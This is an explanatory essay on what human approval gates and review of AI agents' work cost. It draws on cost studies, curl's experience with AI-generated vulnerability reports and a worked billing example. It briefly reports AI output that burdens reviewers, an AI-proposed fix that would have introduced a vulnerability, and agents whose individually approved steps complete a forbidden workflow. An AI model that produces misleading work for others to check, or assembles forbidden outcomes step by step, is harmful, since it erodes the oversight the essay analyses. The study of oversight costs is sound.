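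It isn't clear whether customers agreed to do the checking. Someone who installs an assistant accepts its prompts, but an employer may have chosen the product. Salerno and colleagues cite a comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions over which they have little control. Choosing one doesn't show that a user finds its drawbacks reasonable. Customers who dislike the prompts can shift some of the burden back to the company by leaving, but only if a rival offers something better.

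### Shadow work, security advice and privacy policies

In 1981, the social critic Ivan Illich used the term "shadow work" for unpaid work that people have to do because of how an industrial economy produces and sells things. One of his examples is commuting, which employers need but don't pay for. Confirming an AI's steps fits this description if the product can't be used safely without it. However, unpaid work can be part of a fair bargain, as when people assemble their own furniture to save money.

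In research on administrative burden, Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the costs of dealing with government into learning, compliance and psychological costs. For an approval prompt, the equivalents would be working out what it means, responding to it, and worrying about having got it wrong. Timing the click measures only the response. The other two costs are probably largest for people who know the least about computers, so an average can hide a heavy burden on some users.

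Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are behaving rationally. One of his examples is the advice to read web addresses carefully to avoid phishing, in which a fake site steals a password. He valued time at $14.50 an hour, twice the US minimum wage. If 180 million American adults spent a minute a day on this, it would cost

180 million × (365/60) hours × $14.50 = $15.9 billion a year

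Direct phishing losses were about $60 million a year, or 33 cents per person. Even if the advice prevented all these losses, it would cost about 265 times what it saved. Banks also reimbursed most victims, so many users had almost nothing to gain by following the advice.

Herley's figure for losses leaves out the time victims spend cleaning up, but including it changes little. He estimated that 0.37 percent of users, or about 670,000 people, are phished each year. If each also lost ten hours, that would add $97 million, and following the advice would still cost about 100 times as much as the harm. A better objection is that people already take precautions that reduce the recorded losses. If nobody looked at web addresses, phishing would be more profitable and losses would rise, though they would have to rise enormously to justify spending a minute a day checking addresses.

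His test applies to approval prompts too. The harm a prompt prevents should outweigh the burden on everyone who has to answer it, including the great majority who would have been unharmed without it. His conclusion doesn't automatically carry over, because an agent that can delete a database may do far more than 33 cents of harm per user.

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. A typical privacy policy had about 2,500 words and took 10 minutes to read, so reading every site's policy once would take 244 hours. They put the cost for 221 million users at $781 billion a year, compared with about $21 billion spent on online advertising in the United States.

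Much of that total depends on how time is valued. The estimate uses twice the average wage, or $35.86, for an hour at work, to cover the employer's overheads, and a quarter of the wage, or $4.48, for an hour at home. Only a third of the policies are read at work, but they account for almost four fifths of the cost. If every hour were valued at the average wage, the same reading would cost about $965 billion. At the rate for an hour at home, it would cost about $241 billion.

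A blog post on privacy law, *Calculating the cost of reading online privacy policies* (2008), reported an earlier figure of $365 billion and added that "it doesn't matter because nobody reads them." People who skip the policies do save the time, but they also lose the protection that reading would have given them. Similarly, if a company evaluating an approval prompt assumes that users click without reading, it can count one second instead of five, but then it can't also count the errors that careful readers would catch.

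### What an unpaid minute is worth

If a product's one million users each answered ten confirmations a day, at 5 seconds per confirmation, they would spend a total of about 13,900 hours a day. Five seconds may be too low. Participants in Yan's experiment who decided on every action took about 8 seconds per prompt, which would raise the total to about 22,000 hours.

Each user spends 50 seconds a day, or about five hours a year. If the average user earns $30 an hour, the cost could be any of these:

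| Value of an hour | Basis | Cost per user per year | Cost for all users per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | twice the wage, for time at work | $304 | $833,000 |
| $30 | the wage | $152 | $417,000 |
| $14.50 | twice the US minimum wage, as in Herley | $74 | $201,000 |
| $7.50 | a quarter of the wage, for leisure | $38 | $104,000 |
| $2.37 | users say they would pay $1 a month to avoid the prompts | $12 | $33,000 |

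The highest figure is 25 times the lowest. For people who use the product at work, it is reasonable to value an hour at their wage or more, because their employer loses the time. For leisure, McDonald and Cranor cite studies of people's choices and willingness to pay that value an hour at a quarter of take-home pay.

Asking people what they would pay to avoid confirmation prompts can be a poor measure of the burden. Some may answer "nothing" because they think the company should remove the prompts for free, and richer users can offer more for the same relief. People may also demand much more to accept five hours of clicking than they would pay to avoid it. A company could instead offer randomly chosen users different discounts for keeping the confirmations on and see who accepts, though their choices would reflect how much they trust the AI to act without asking as well as how much the prompts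 bother them.

One way to avoid putting a price on time is to compare the hours users spend on confirmations with the hours the confirmations save. If a serious mistake takes ten hours to clean up, the confirmations save time only if they prevent about one such mistake a year for every two users. Even if they don't save time, they might be worthwhile if the mistakes also cost money or do irreparable damage.

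Someone who uses 30 products with 5-second prompts would spend 25 minutes a day answering them. Yet each designer can dismiss the time their own prompt takes by arguing, as some do about travel, that short stretches of time are worth little. Herley compares users' attention to a common pasture that villagers overgraze because each one considers only his own animals.

These valuations can change which design looks cheaper. Suppose an automated check costs half a cent per action and catches the same errors as users do. Replacing all ten million daily confirmations would cost the company $50,000 a day, so the prompts look cheaper if it counts only its own spending. If it also counts users' time, the check is cheaper whenever an hour of that time is worth more than $3.60, as it is in every row of the table but the last. A company could account for users' time by charging its product teams a few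 cents for every prompt they show.

### What only the user knows

Sometimes the user is also the person who can answer most quickly. In the cancellation example, only the customer could have known which order he meant. If the system had asked him, "Cancel the blue jacket, due on Thursday?", he would probably have noticed the mistake. The question takes him 5 seconds, while the mistake took a colleague half an hour to fix. Asking therefore saves time overall if it prevents more than one such mistake in every 360 cancellations.

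No expert or automated check can fully replace what users know about their own plans. A second model can detect that a payment is unusually large, but it may have no record that the user has just agreed to buy a car. Users lose this advantage when they have to judge something they don't understand, such as whether a shell command is safe.

Asking for consent can also matter when it catches no errors. People may want to decide for themselves whether to send money or a message in their own name, even if the AI would always have chosen correctly. Similarly, if a patient agrees to every treatment her doctor proposes, that doesn't show the doctor could have stopped asking. Some users wouldn't regard the 5 seconds as a cost for decisions like these.

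*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. For example, a user might tell an agent never to publish customer data, but separately let it read a customer list and post to a public page. If each prompt shows only the current step, he could approve both without consenting to the result. This supports asking about the consequences people care about rather than about every step.

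The paper proposes a display that shows the combined effect the pending action would have with earlier ones. In a test, reviewers who used it understood the situation better, decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions than reviewers who saw the same evidence in a log. The sample was too small to be sure of the difference in unsafe approvals, but if the result holds, better information can make consent less demanding and more meaningful.

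Asking users for consent can also benefit the company while burdening the user. A user who approves a command he can't judge takes on the work and some of the responsibility, but gains little control.

### Colleagues who receive unchecked output

Suppose an employee has an AI write a report in 10 minutes that would have taken him two hours, and sends it to four colleagues without checking it. Each spends 40 minutes finding out that the figures don't add up. He saved 110 minutes and they lost 160, so the company lost 50 minutes overall, though a survey of only the employee would show a large gain.

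In 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 US office workers about "workslop", their name for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to correct or complete it. About 40 percent said they had received some in the previous month, and estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal with.

These numbers show that many people feel burdened, but they are weak evidence of how much time is lost. Recipients often have to guess whether a colleague used AI, and bad cases are easier to remember than trivial ones. People also sent each other poor work before AI, and the survey can't show how much of the two hours is new. The developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. A company could get better evidence by recording how long recipients spend on a random sample of documents, some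 written with AI and some without.

Some software practitioners also report in *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) that checking AI output can take more effort than the AI saved. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries with code review experience. Respondents objected mostly to missing context. They were willing to review AI-written code if the sender explained its purpose, kept it to a manageable size, tested it and would answer for it later.

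Rahman and colleagues call the work reviewers have to do when these things are missing "reviewability debt". The sender could often supply them with much less effort, because he knows why he wanted the change and can explain it in two minutes, while a reviewer might need twenty to work it out from the code. The survey relies on what people say they would do in hypothetical cases, so it doesn't measure how long either task takes. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

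An employer can correct this kind of cost shifting more easily than the other kinds because it pays both the sender and the recipient, whereas a volunteer and a stranger have no shared employer. It can require senders to check their work first, or charge the recipients' time to the project that produced the document.

### Open-source maintainers

Many open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use, accept bug reports and code from strangers. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide what to act on. The senders did not set up this approval step and do not supply the labor it requires.

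The project with perhaps the best records is curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. It used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. According to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), AI-generated reports reduced the valid share from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. If assessing a report takes three hours, the team would have spent 18 hours per valid report before and 60 to 90 hours afterwards. Three hours is an assumption, but curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, gives a range of hours to days per issue in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

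curl tried to return some of the work to the people sending reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, it asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reported that seven submissions arrived within 16 hours in January 2026 and that none identified a vulnerability. The project ended the rewards on February 1.

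In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that the challenge was now a large number of accurate ones. Ending the rewards probably doesn't fully explain the change. Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, a Swedish news report from April, lists more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, that told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

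curl received a report every 50 hours on average in 2025 and one a day by April 2026. In his weekly report of October 24, 2026, Stenberg described receiving about ten a day over a weekend and the following days. If each took three hours, the small team would have 30 hours of work a day. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that he doesn't expect anyone to give up evenings and weekends as he does, but several teammates do anyway.

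Accurate reports are harder to refuse than invented ones. Stenberg argues that ignoring a real flaw because an AI found it would leave users vulnerable, and some of the team also have contracts that require them to keep curl secure. The benefit to billions of installations could easily outweigh the time the team spends on the reports, but the team receives little of that benefit. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that he most needs paying customers, so that curl can pay people to work on it.

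Maintainers can also limit what they accept. Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) reported that curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for five weeks from July 1. In October, the project limited each contributor to two open pull requests and decided to handle less serious vulnerabilities in public, where others can help. These measures shift some of the burden again. While the project accepts no reports, its users bear the risk of any flaw that someone finds but can't report.

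#### The effect on other projects

Afroz and colleagues looked for a wider effect in 294 popular projects. They used the trend from 2023 and 2024 to predict the number of pull requests in 2025. The actual number was 6.8 percent higher, an extra 520 or so a week, or about 27,000 over the year. People who contributed to a project only once had their pull requests accepted 18 percent less often than predicted.

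One-time contributors account for only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, so strangers with AI tools probably didn't cause most of the additional work. Nearly all the rest came from repeat contributors, whose acceptance rate fell by only 3.5 percent. The study didn't identify which pull requests involved AI, and it had no comparison group of projects without it, so anything else that changed in 2025 could have contributed to the results.

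If each extra pull request took half an hour to review, the 27,000 would take 13,500 hours a year. The million users of the imaginary product spend slightly more time than that on confirmations in one day, but each user loses only 50 seconds, whereas a few maintainers per project share the reviews. Valued at the same hourly rate, the two totals are nearly the same, even though losing an hour is probably worse for someone who has already given up her weekend.

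#### When the maintainers agreed

A later case shows what changes when the person who does the checking has agreed to it. In October 2026, curl enrolled in a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects for security flaws. Anthropic pays for the scan, and the project assesses the results. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the first delivery, which claimed 45 vulnerabilities:

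| The team's verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, the proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability the report described. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, and Stenberg considered the reports high quality apart from the tendency to label bugs as vulnerabilities. The team filed them gradually over several days to spread out the work. About two weeks after delivery, 11 of the problems were still unfixed.

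The assessment took the team's time even though the team had asked for the scan. The team enrolled voluntarily and can leave, and Stenberg writes that it may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial. Anthropic therefore has a reason to filter the findings before sending the next batch.

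## Three ways of adding up the cost, applied to one case

Whether the gate in the billing case is expensive depends on what the company adds up. The reviewer's wages, the delay to each change and the value of her other work all give different answers. There are three common methods:

- Per-task accounting asks what one finished item costs. It adds the human minutes, at some hourly rate, to the price of the AI.
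- Wall-clock throughput asks how long an item takes from start to finish and how many items the company can finish in a day.
- Opportunity cost asks what people would have achieved in the time the gate takes up.

### The billing case under each method

| Method | Gated | Autonomous | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per task: labor and AI | $10 | $1.90 | 5.3 times, or $8.10 |
| Per task: with waiting at the gate | $18 | $1.90 | 9.5 times, or $16.10 |
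| Wall clock: time per change | 36 minutes | 12 minutes | 3 times, or 24 minutes |
| Wall clock: output when 60 changes arrive a day | 60 | 60 | none |
| Wall clock: output when 160 changes arrive a day | 80 | 160 | half the output |
| Opportunity cost: reviewer would be idle | $1 | $1 | none in labor |
| Opportunity cost: reviewer's hour is worth $400 elsewhere | $41 | $5 | 8.2 times, or $36 |

The table leaves out rework, resumption costs and losses from the errors the gate is meant to prevent, so it can't show whether the gate is worth having. A gap of $16.10 per change comes to $966 a day, and the gate would pay for itself if it prevented more than that in daily losses.

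In the first row, each gated change costs $10, made up of $9 for six minutes of review and $1 for the AI. The autonomous version needs a review for only one change in ten, which lowers the average cost to $1.90. The gated version is therefore 5.3 times as expensive, but the difference of $8.10 is 9 percent of the $90 it costs to make a change by hand. Compared with manual work, the gated version saves 89 percent and the autonomous version 98 percent. Both comparisons are correct, so people could cite the ratio to argue for autonomous software or the 9 percent to defend the gate.

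The average change spends 24 minutes at the gate, including the review. At $20 per change-hour, that time costs another $8. It also means each change takes 36 minutes instead of 12, but the reviewer keeps up, so 60 changes are finished each day with or without the gate. A company whose customers don't notice a half-hour delay could reasonably ignore the extra time.

The company can't ignore the gap if the AI prepares 160 changes a day, which would require at least four copies running at once. The reviewer can finish only 80, so the backlog would reach 400 changes after five days. The autonomous version would need 16 inspections a day, and one person could do enough inspections to cover 800 changes a day. The company could restore the lost output by hiring reviewers. Two would have no slack, so it would need three, at $2,160 a day. If they had nothing else to do, review would cost $13.50 per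 change instead of $9.

The last row assumes that every minute of review displaces work worth $400 an hour. But the reviewer has two free hours a day even with the gate in place. If there are only two hours of such work a day, she can already do it all, and removing the gate gains nothing. If there are four hours, removing the gate lets her do the other two, worth $800 a day or about $13 per change. The full $36 requires 7.4 hours of this work a day, which is all the time she would have left after inspecting the sample.

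The dollar figures fit one formula. Let *V* be the value of an hour of the reviewer's time and *h* the cost of a change-hour. The autonomous version saves nine tenths of a six-minute review, or 0.09 hours, and avoids 0.4 hours at the gate. Therefore:

gap per change = 0.09*V* + 0.4*h*

With *V* at $90 and *h* at zero, the gap is $8.10. With *V* at zero and *h* at $20, it is $8, so the gate costs money even when the reviewer would otherwise be idle. With *V* at $400 and *h* at $20, it is $44. The company can measure the two coefficients with a log and a stopwatch, but it has to estimate *V* and *h*, and most of the disagreement is about those estimates. The formula also holds only while the reviewer keeps up. At 160 changes a day the reviewer can't, and the delay has no stable average.

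### Choices that change the result

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of method. *GDPval* (2025), an evaluation of AI on professional tasks, calculates speed in several ways from the same data. In the part of the data that Lijo analyzes, experts needed 404 minutes per task and GPT-5 needed about 4.5, which makes the model 90 times faster. *GDPval* calls this the naive ratio. Once an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft, the whole process is only 3.6 times faster:

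404/(4.5 + 109) = 3.6

Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39 percent of the time. If the expert redid the other 61 percent of tasks from scratch, the process would be only 1.1 times faster. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a draft that is worse than the expert's can still be good enough or need only a small correction. The 3.6 figure is optimistic because it assumes corrections take no time. Lijo points out that the hundredfold gain in the announcement of the results referred only to the model's time.

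A baseline of manual work also assumes that people would have done the same work without AI. The research organization Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex project would have needed to produce their accepted code changes by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates exceeded 24 hours for 8 percent of the contributors' days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, partly because the engineers would have built less without AI.

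Making 60 billing changes a day by hand would take seven or eight people. Suppose the company would have made only 15 of them, and the other 45 are worth $30 each. The AI's benefit is then $2,700 a day instead of $5,400. The labor gap between the two versions is still $486 a day, but that is now 18 percent of the benefit instead of 9 percent.

An expense shared by both versions changes the ratio of their costs but not the difference. If the AI cost $10 per change instead of $1, the gated version would cost $19 and the autonomous one $10.90. The ratio would fall from 5.3 to 1.7, while the difference would stay at $8.10. Review time also affects the ratio. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, ordinary review of high-risk cases cost a median of 8.0 times as much as ordinary review combined with AI flags when each flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much when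 each took 10 minutes. The two approaches met the error target in the same places with either checking time.

The average gated change costs $18, including waiting. The marginal cost of one more change a day is about $42 if the reviewer has other work to do, because that change also delays the ones behind it, which adds a congestion cost of $24. Exempting a small category from review could therefore save about $40 per change, more than twice the average gap. The saving per change shrinks as the category grows, because each change removed from the queue reduces congestion.

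The average wait of 36 minutes per change counts only working hours. About three of the 60 changes also wait 16 hours each overnight, and including those hours raises the average to 84 minutes. If a delay at night were as expensive as one during the day, the overnight hours would also add $16 to the cost per change.

The result also depends on whose time the company counts. If customers approved the changes, the gated version would cost the company $1 per change and look cheaper than the autonomous version, at $1.90, even though people would spend ten times as long on review. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) shows a related problem in auditing, where AI agents took a median of 7 to 12 minutes on tasks that auditors estimated at 2 to 12 hours. *FinancialAuditBench* notes that these estimates don't establish how much time a firm would save, because they exclude senior review and corrective rework.

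### Code written and software released

What counts as output can matter even more, as in Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting platform GitHub. It covers tools that complete code as people type, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work independently. The figures below are the combined effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

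| What counts as output | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent while releases rose by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025 but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't. A company that counted code would report a large gain even if use of its products hadn't increased.

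Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that comes after the code, such as review and release decisions. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Let *A* be the factor by which the previous stage's output grows, and *θ* the share of any small increase that the next stage would pass on. Their estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

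[*θA*^(−3) + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

With *θ* at 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26 percent. A company that removes one gate may therefore gain little if the work then arrives at another. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer advises companies to move resources to the bottlenecks late in the process.

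The decline from code to releases fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The elasticity comes from fitting the model to that decline, so it can't independently confirm that human work is the cause. Much of the extra code may have little value, and the data, which cover public projects, measure quality only indirectly. The 30 percent also includes no contribution from agents that work independently, because they can't publish releases themselves.

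The result also depends on how the study averages its data. Suppose one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another goes from 50 to 55. Their average gain is 55 percent, but their combined output rises from 52 commits to 59, a gain of 13 percent. Demirer and colleagues report the average of individual gains, which describes a typical developer. For agents that work alongside people, commits rose by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active. A company interested in its total output should expect an effect closer to 62 percent.

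The study compares work with AI to work without it, so it doesn't measure the difference between gated and autonomous systems. Its closest evidence is the contribution of independent agents, whose commits equaled about a third of what their users had produced before.

### The claim of 25 percent more pull requests

Anthropic claims that auto-mode users on team and enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests. The figure concerns approval gates directly and measures throughput in pull requests. The company doesn't describe the comparison group, the period or any adjustment for differences between users.

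Before August 2026, people had to turn auto mode on themselves, and those who did may already have been more productive. Suppose heavy users ship 10 pull requests a week and light users ship 5, whichever mode they use. If half of the auto-mode users are heavy users but only a fifth of the others are, auto-mode users will average 7.5 pull requests a week and the others 6, a 25 percent difference that auto mode did not cause.

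Demirer and colleagues tried to reduce the same difficulty. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier and had opened a pull request on the corresponding date. They also tested adoption of Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't rely on AI. Its adopters still made 23 percent more commits in the long run. Docker may itself make developers more productive, and commits aren't pull requests, but the result is a reason for caution about a difference of 25 percent between people who chose a tool and people who didn't.

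Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, most of the cost gap would still be unknown. A developer who works the same hours and ships 25 percent more pull requests spends 20 percent less time on each. But the claim doesn't cover the time of anyone who may have to review them. If the billing reviewer received 25 percent more changes, she would have 75 a day, and the average wait would rise from 18 minutes to 90.

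Anthropic could get better evidence by comparing how output changed for team and enterprise customers while their defaults differed. Auto mode became the default for team plans on August 14, but enterprise customers still had to turn it on, which the company planned to change within about a month. This comparison would avoid relying on individual users' choices, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Assigning the default at random would be better still. Either way, the company should count merged pull requests and the hours people spent reviewing them.

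### The same reliability with different amounts of review

The billing case compares requiring approval for every change with requiring it for none, but many companies could choose something in between. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a method for finding the cheapest such arrangement that reaches a required level of reliability. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In a typical audit, an agent searched a patient's records to decide whether the patient had developed kidney injury after a CT scan.

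Each agent stated how confident it was in its verdict. If its confidence fell below a threshold, the case went to a human reviewer. Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The expected cost per case was:

price of the AI + cost of a review × share of cases reviewed

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. Meeting a reliability target of 76 percent required reviewing 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its errors. The results imply that about 84 percent of the verdicts Sonnet 5 issued without review were right, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4.

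The size of this gap also depends on the method. If a review cost $9 and an AI run $1, as in the billing case, the cost per case would be $4.53 with GPT-5.4 and $3.66 with Sonnet 5. If the reviewer's time were worth $400 an hour, the costs would be $16.68 and $12.84. A reviewer who can check 80 cases a day could support about 204 cases a day with GPT-5.4 and 270 with Sonnet 5. These calculations assume that every review takes the same time, although the cases an agent is unsure about may well take longer.

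For this comparison, Chatrath and colleagues also assumed that human reviewers would get 90 percent of the escalated cases right, but nobody actually reviewed those cases. They also calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still meet the target, which was 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5. A company that doubts its reviewers can measure their success rate and see whether it is high enough.

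The two systems also differed in reliability. The system using Sonnet 5 needed less review and was more reliable, at an estimated 85.6 percent compared with 82.8 percent for the one using GPT-5.4. Chatrath and colleagues added a safety margin of five percentage points when choosing thresholds, and an agent that states only a few confidence levels offers few thresholds to choose from. In another pair, the system with the better confidence signal sent 61.9 percent of cases to review, compared with 33.9 percent for the other, because the nearest available threshold sent people far more cases than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore call review shares at a single target noisy and recommend comparing systems across many targets.

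### Which method suits which decision

Per-task accounting works well for deciding whether to use the AI, or what to charge for its work, as long as volume is steady and reviewers have time to spare. In the billing case, both versions cost far less than the $90 for manual work, so the company hardly needs a more precise figure.

A company that wants to promise customers a delivery time or triple its volume needs wall-clock figures. Per-task accounting can mislead it because minutes per task can fall while waits grow, an effect Bartolucci and Vivo call the "variance wedge".

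Opportunity cost is most useful for deciding who should review. Suppose a specialist whose time is worth $400 an hour and a colleague whose time is worth $90 would catch the same errors. Giving the reviews to the colleague would save $31 per change, though the time at the gate and the daily output would stay the same. If the colleague catches fewer errors, the company has to weigh the extra losses against the $31 saving.

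To decide whether to keep the gate, the company needs to know the value of the time, the cost of the delay and the losses from errors. It also needs to consider how many changes a day it expects next year, because a gate that costs the company little at 60 changes a day may halve output at 160.

### How double counting arises

Combining the methods can easily count the same cost twice. If each six-minute review displaces work worth $40, the company should count $40 per review and not add $9 for the reviewer's wages.

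Adding the congestion price to the total can cause a larger error. The $8 charged to each change for its time at the gate already covers its wait behind other changes. If the company also charges each change $24 for holding up the changes behind it, the daily cost of delay comes to $1,920 instead of the actual $480.

During a six-minute review, the reviewer loses six minutes of other work and the customer waits six minutes longer. The company should count both losses, even though they cover the same six minutes, because two different people bear them. But if the $20 per change-hour already includes the wages of colleagues who can't continue without the change, the company shouldn't count those colleagues' lost hours again as labor.

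A backlog creates a similar choice. At 160 changes a day, the company can count either the cost of the delay to changes it eventually reviews or the lost value of changes it abandons. Counting both would treat the same changes as both late and never made.

When agent sessions overlap, adding up their durations can also count the same minutes twice. To avoid this when estimating time savings from coding agents, METR (2026) added up the ten-minute windows in which a staff member typed at least one message, counting each window once even if the person was using several sessions.

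### What a fair report should disclose

Readers can check a claim about the cost gap, and apply their own prices to it, if the report gives minutes, hours and items before it converts them to money. It should state:

- what counts as a finished item, and how long the report follows each item to see whether it stays correct;
- what the gated system is compared with, and how people came to use one version or the other;
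- the minutes each group of people spent, including customers and others whom the company doesn't pay;
- the average time from start to finish and the time of the slowest 5 percent, in working and calendar hours;
- the number of items arriving each day, and the most that reviewers could handle;
- the prices assumed for an hour of work and an hour of delay, with their sources;
- the error rate, the catch rate and the time spent on rework, or a clear statement that nobody measured them.

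The slowest cases should be reported separately from the average. If review times in the billing case follow an exponential distribution, about one change in 20 spends more than 72 minutes at the gate, three times the average.

The report should also recalculate the result with different prices. In the billing case, the gap is $16.10 per change if a change-hour costs $20, $12.10 if it costs $10, and $24.10 if it costs $40. If a plausible price would reverse the decision, the company should measure that price before it removes the gate or hires another reviewer.
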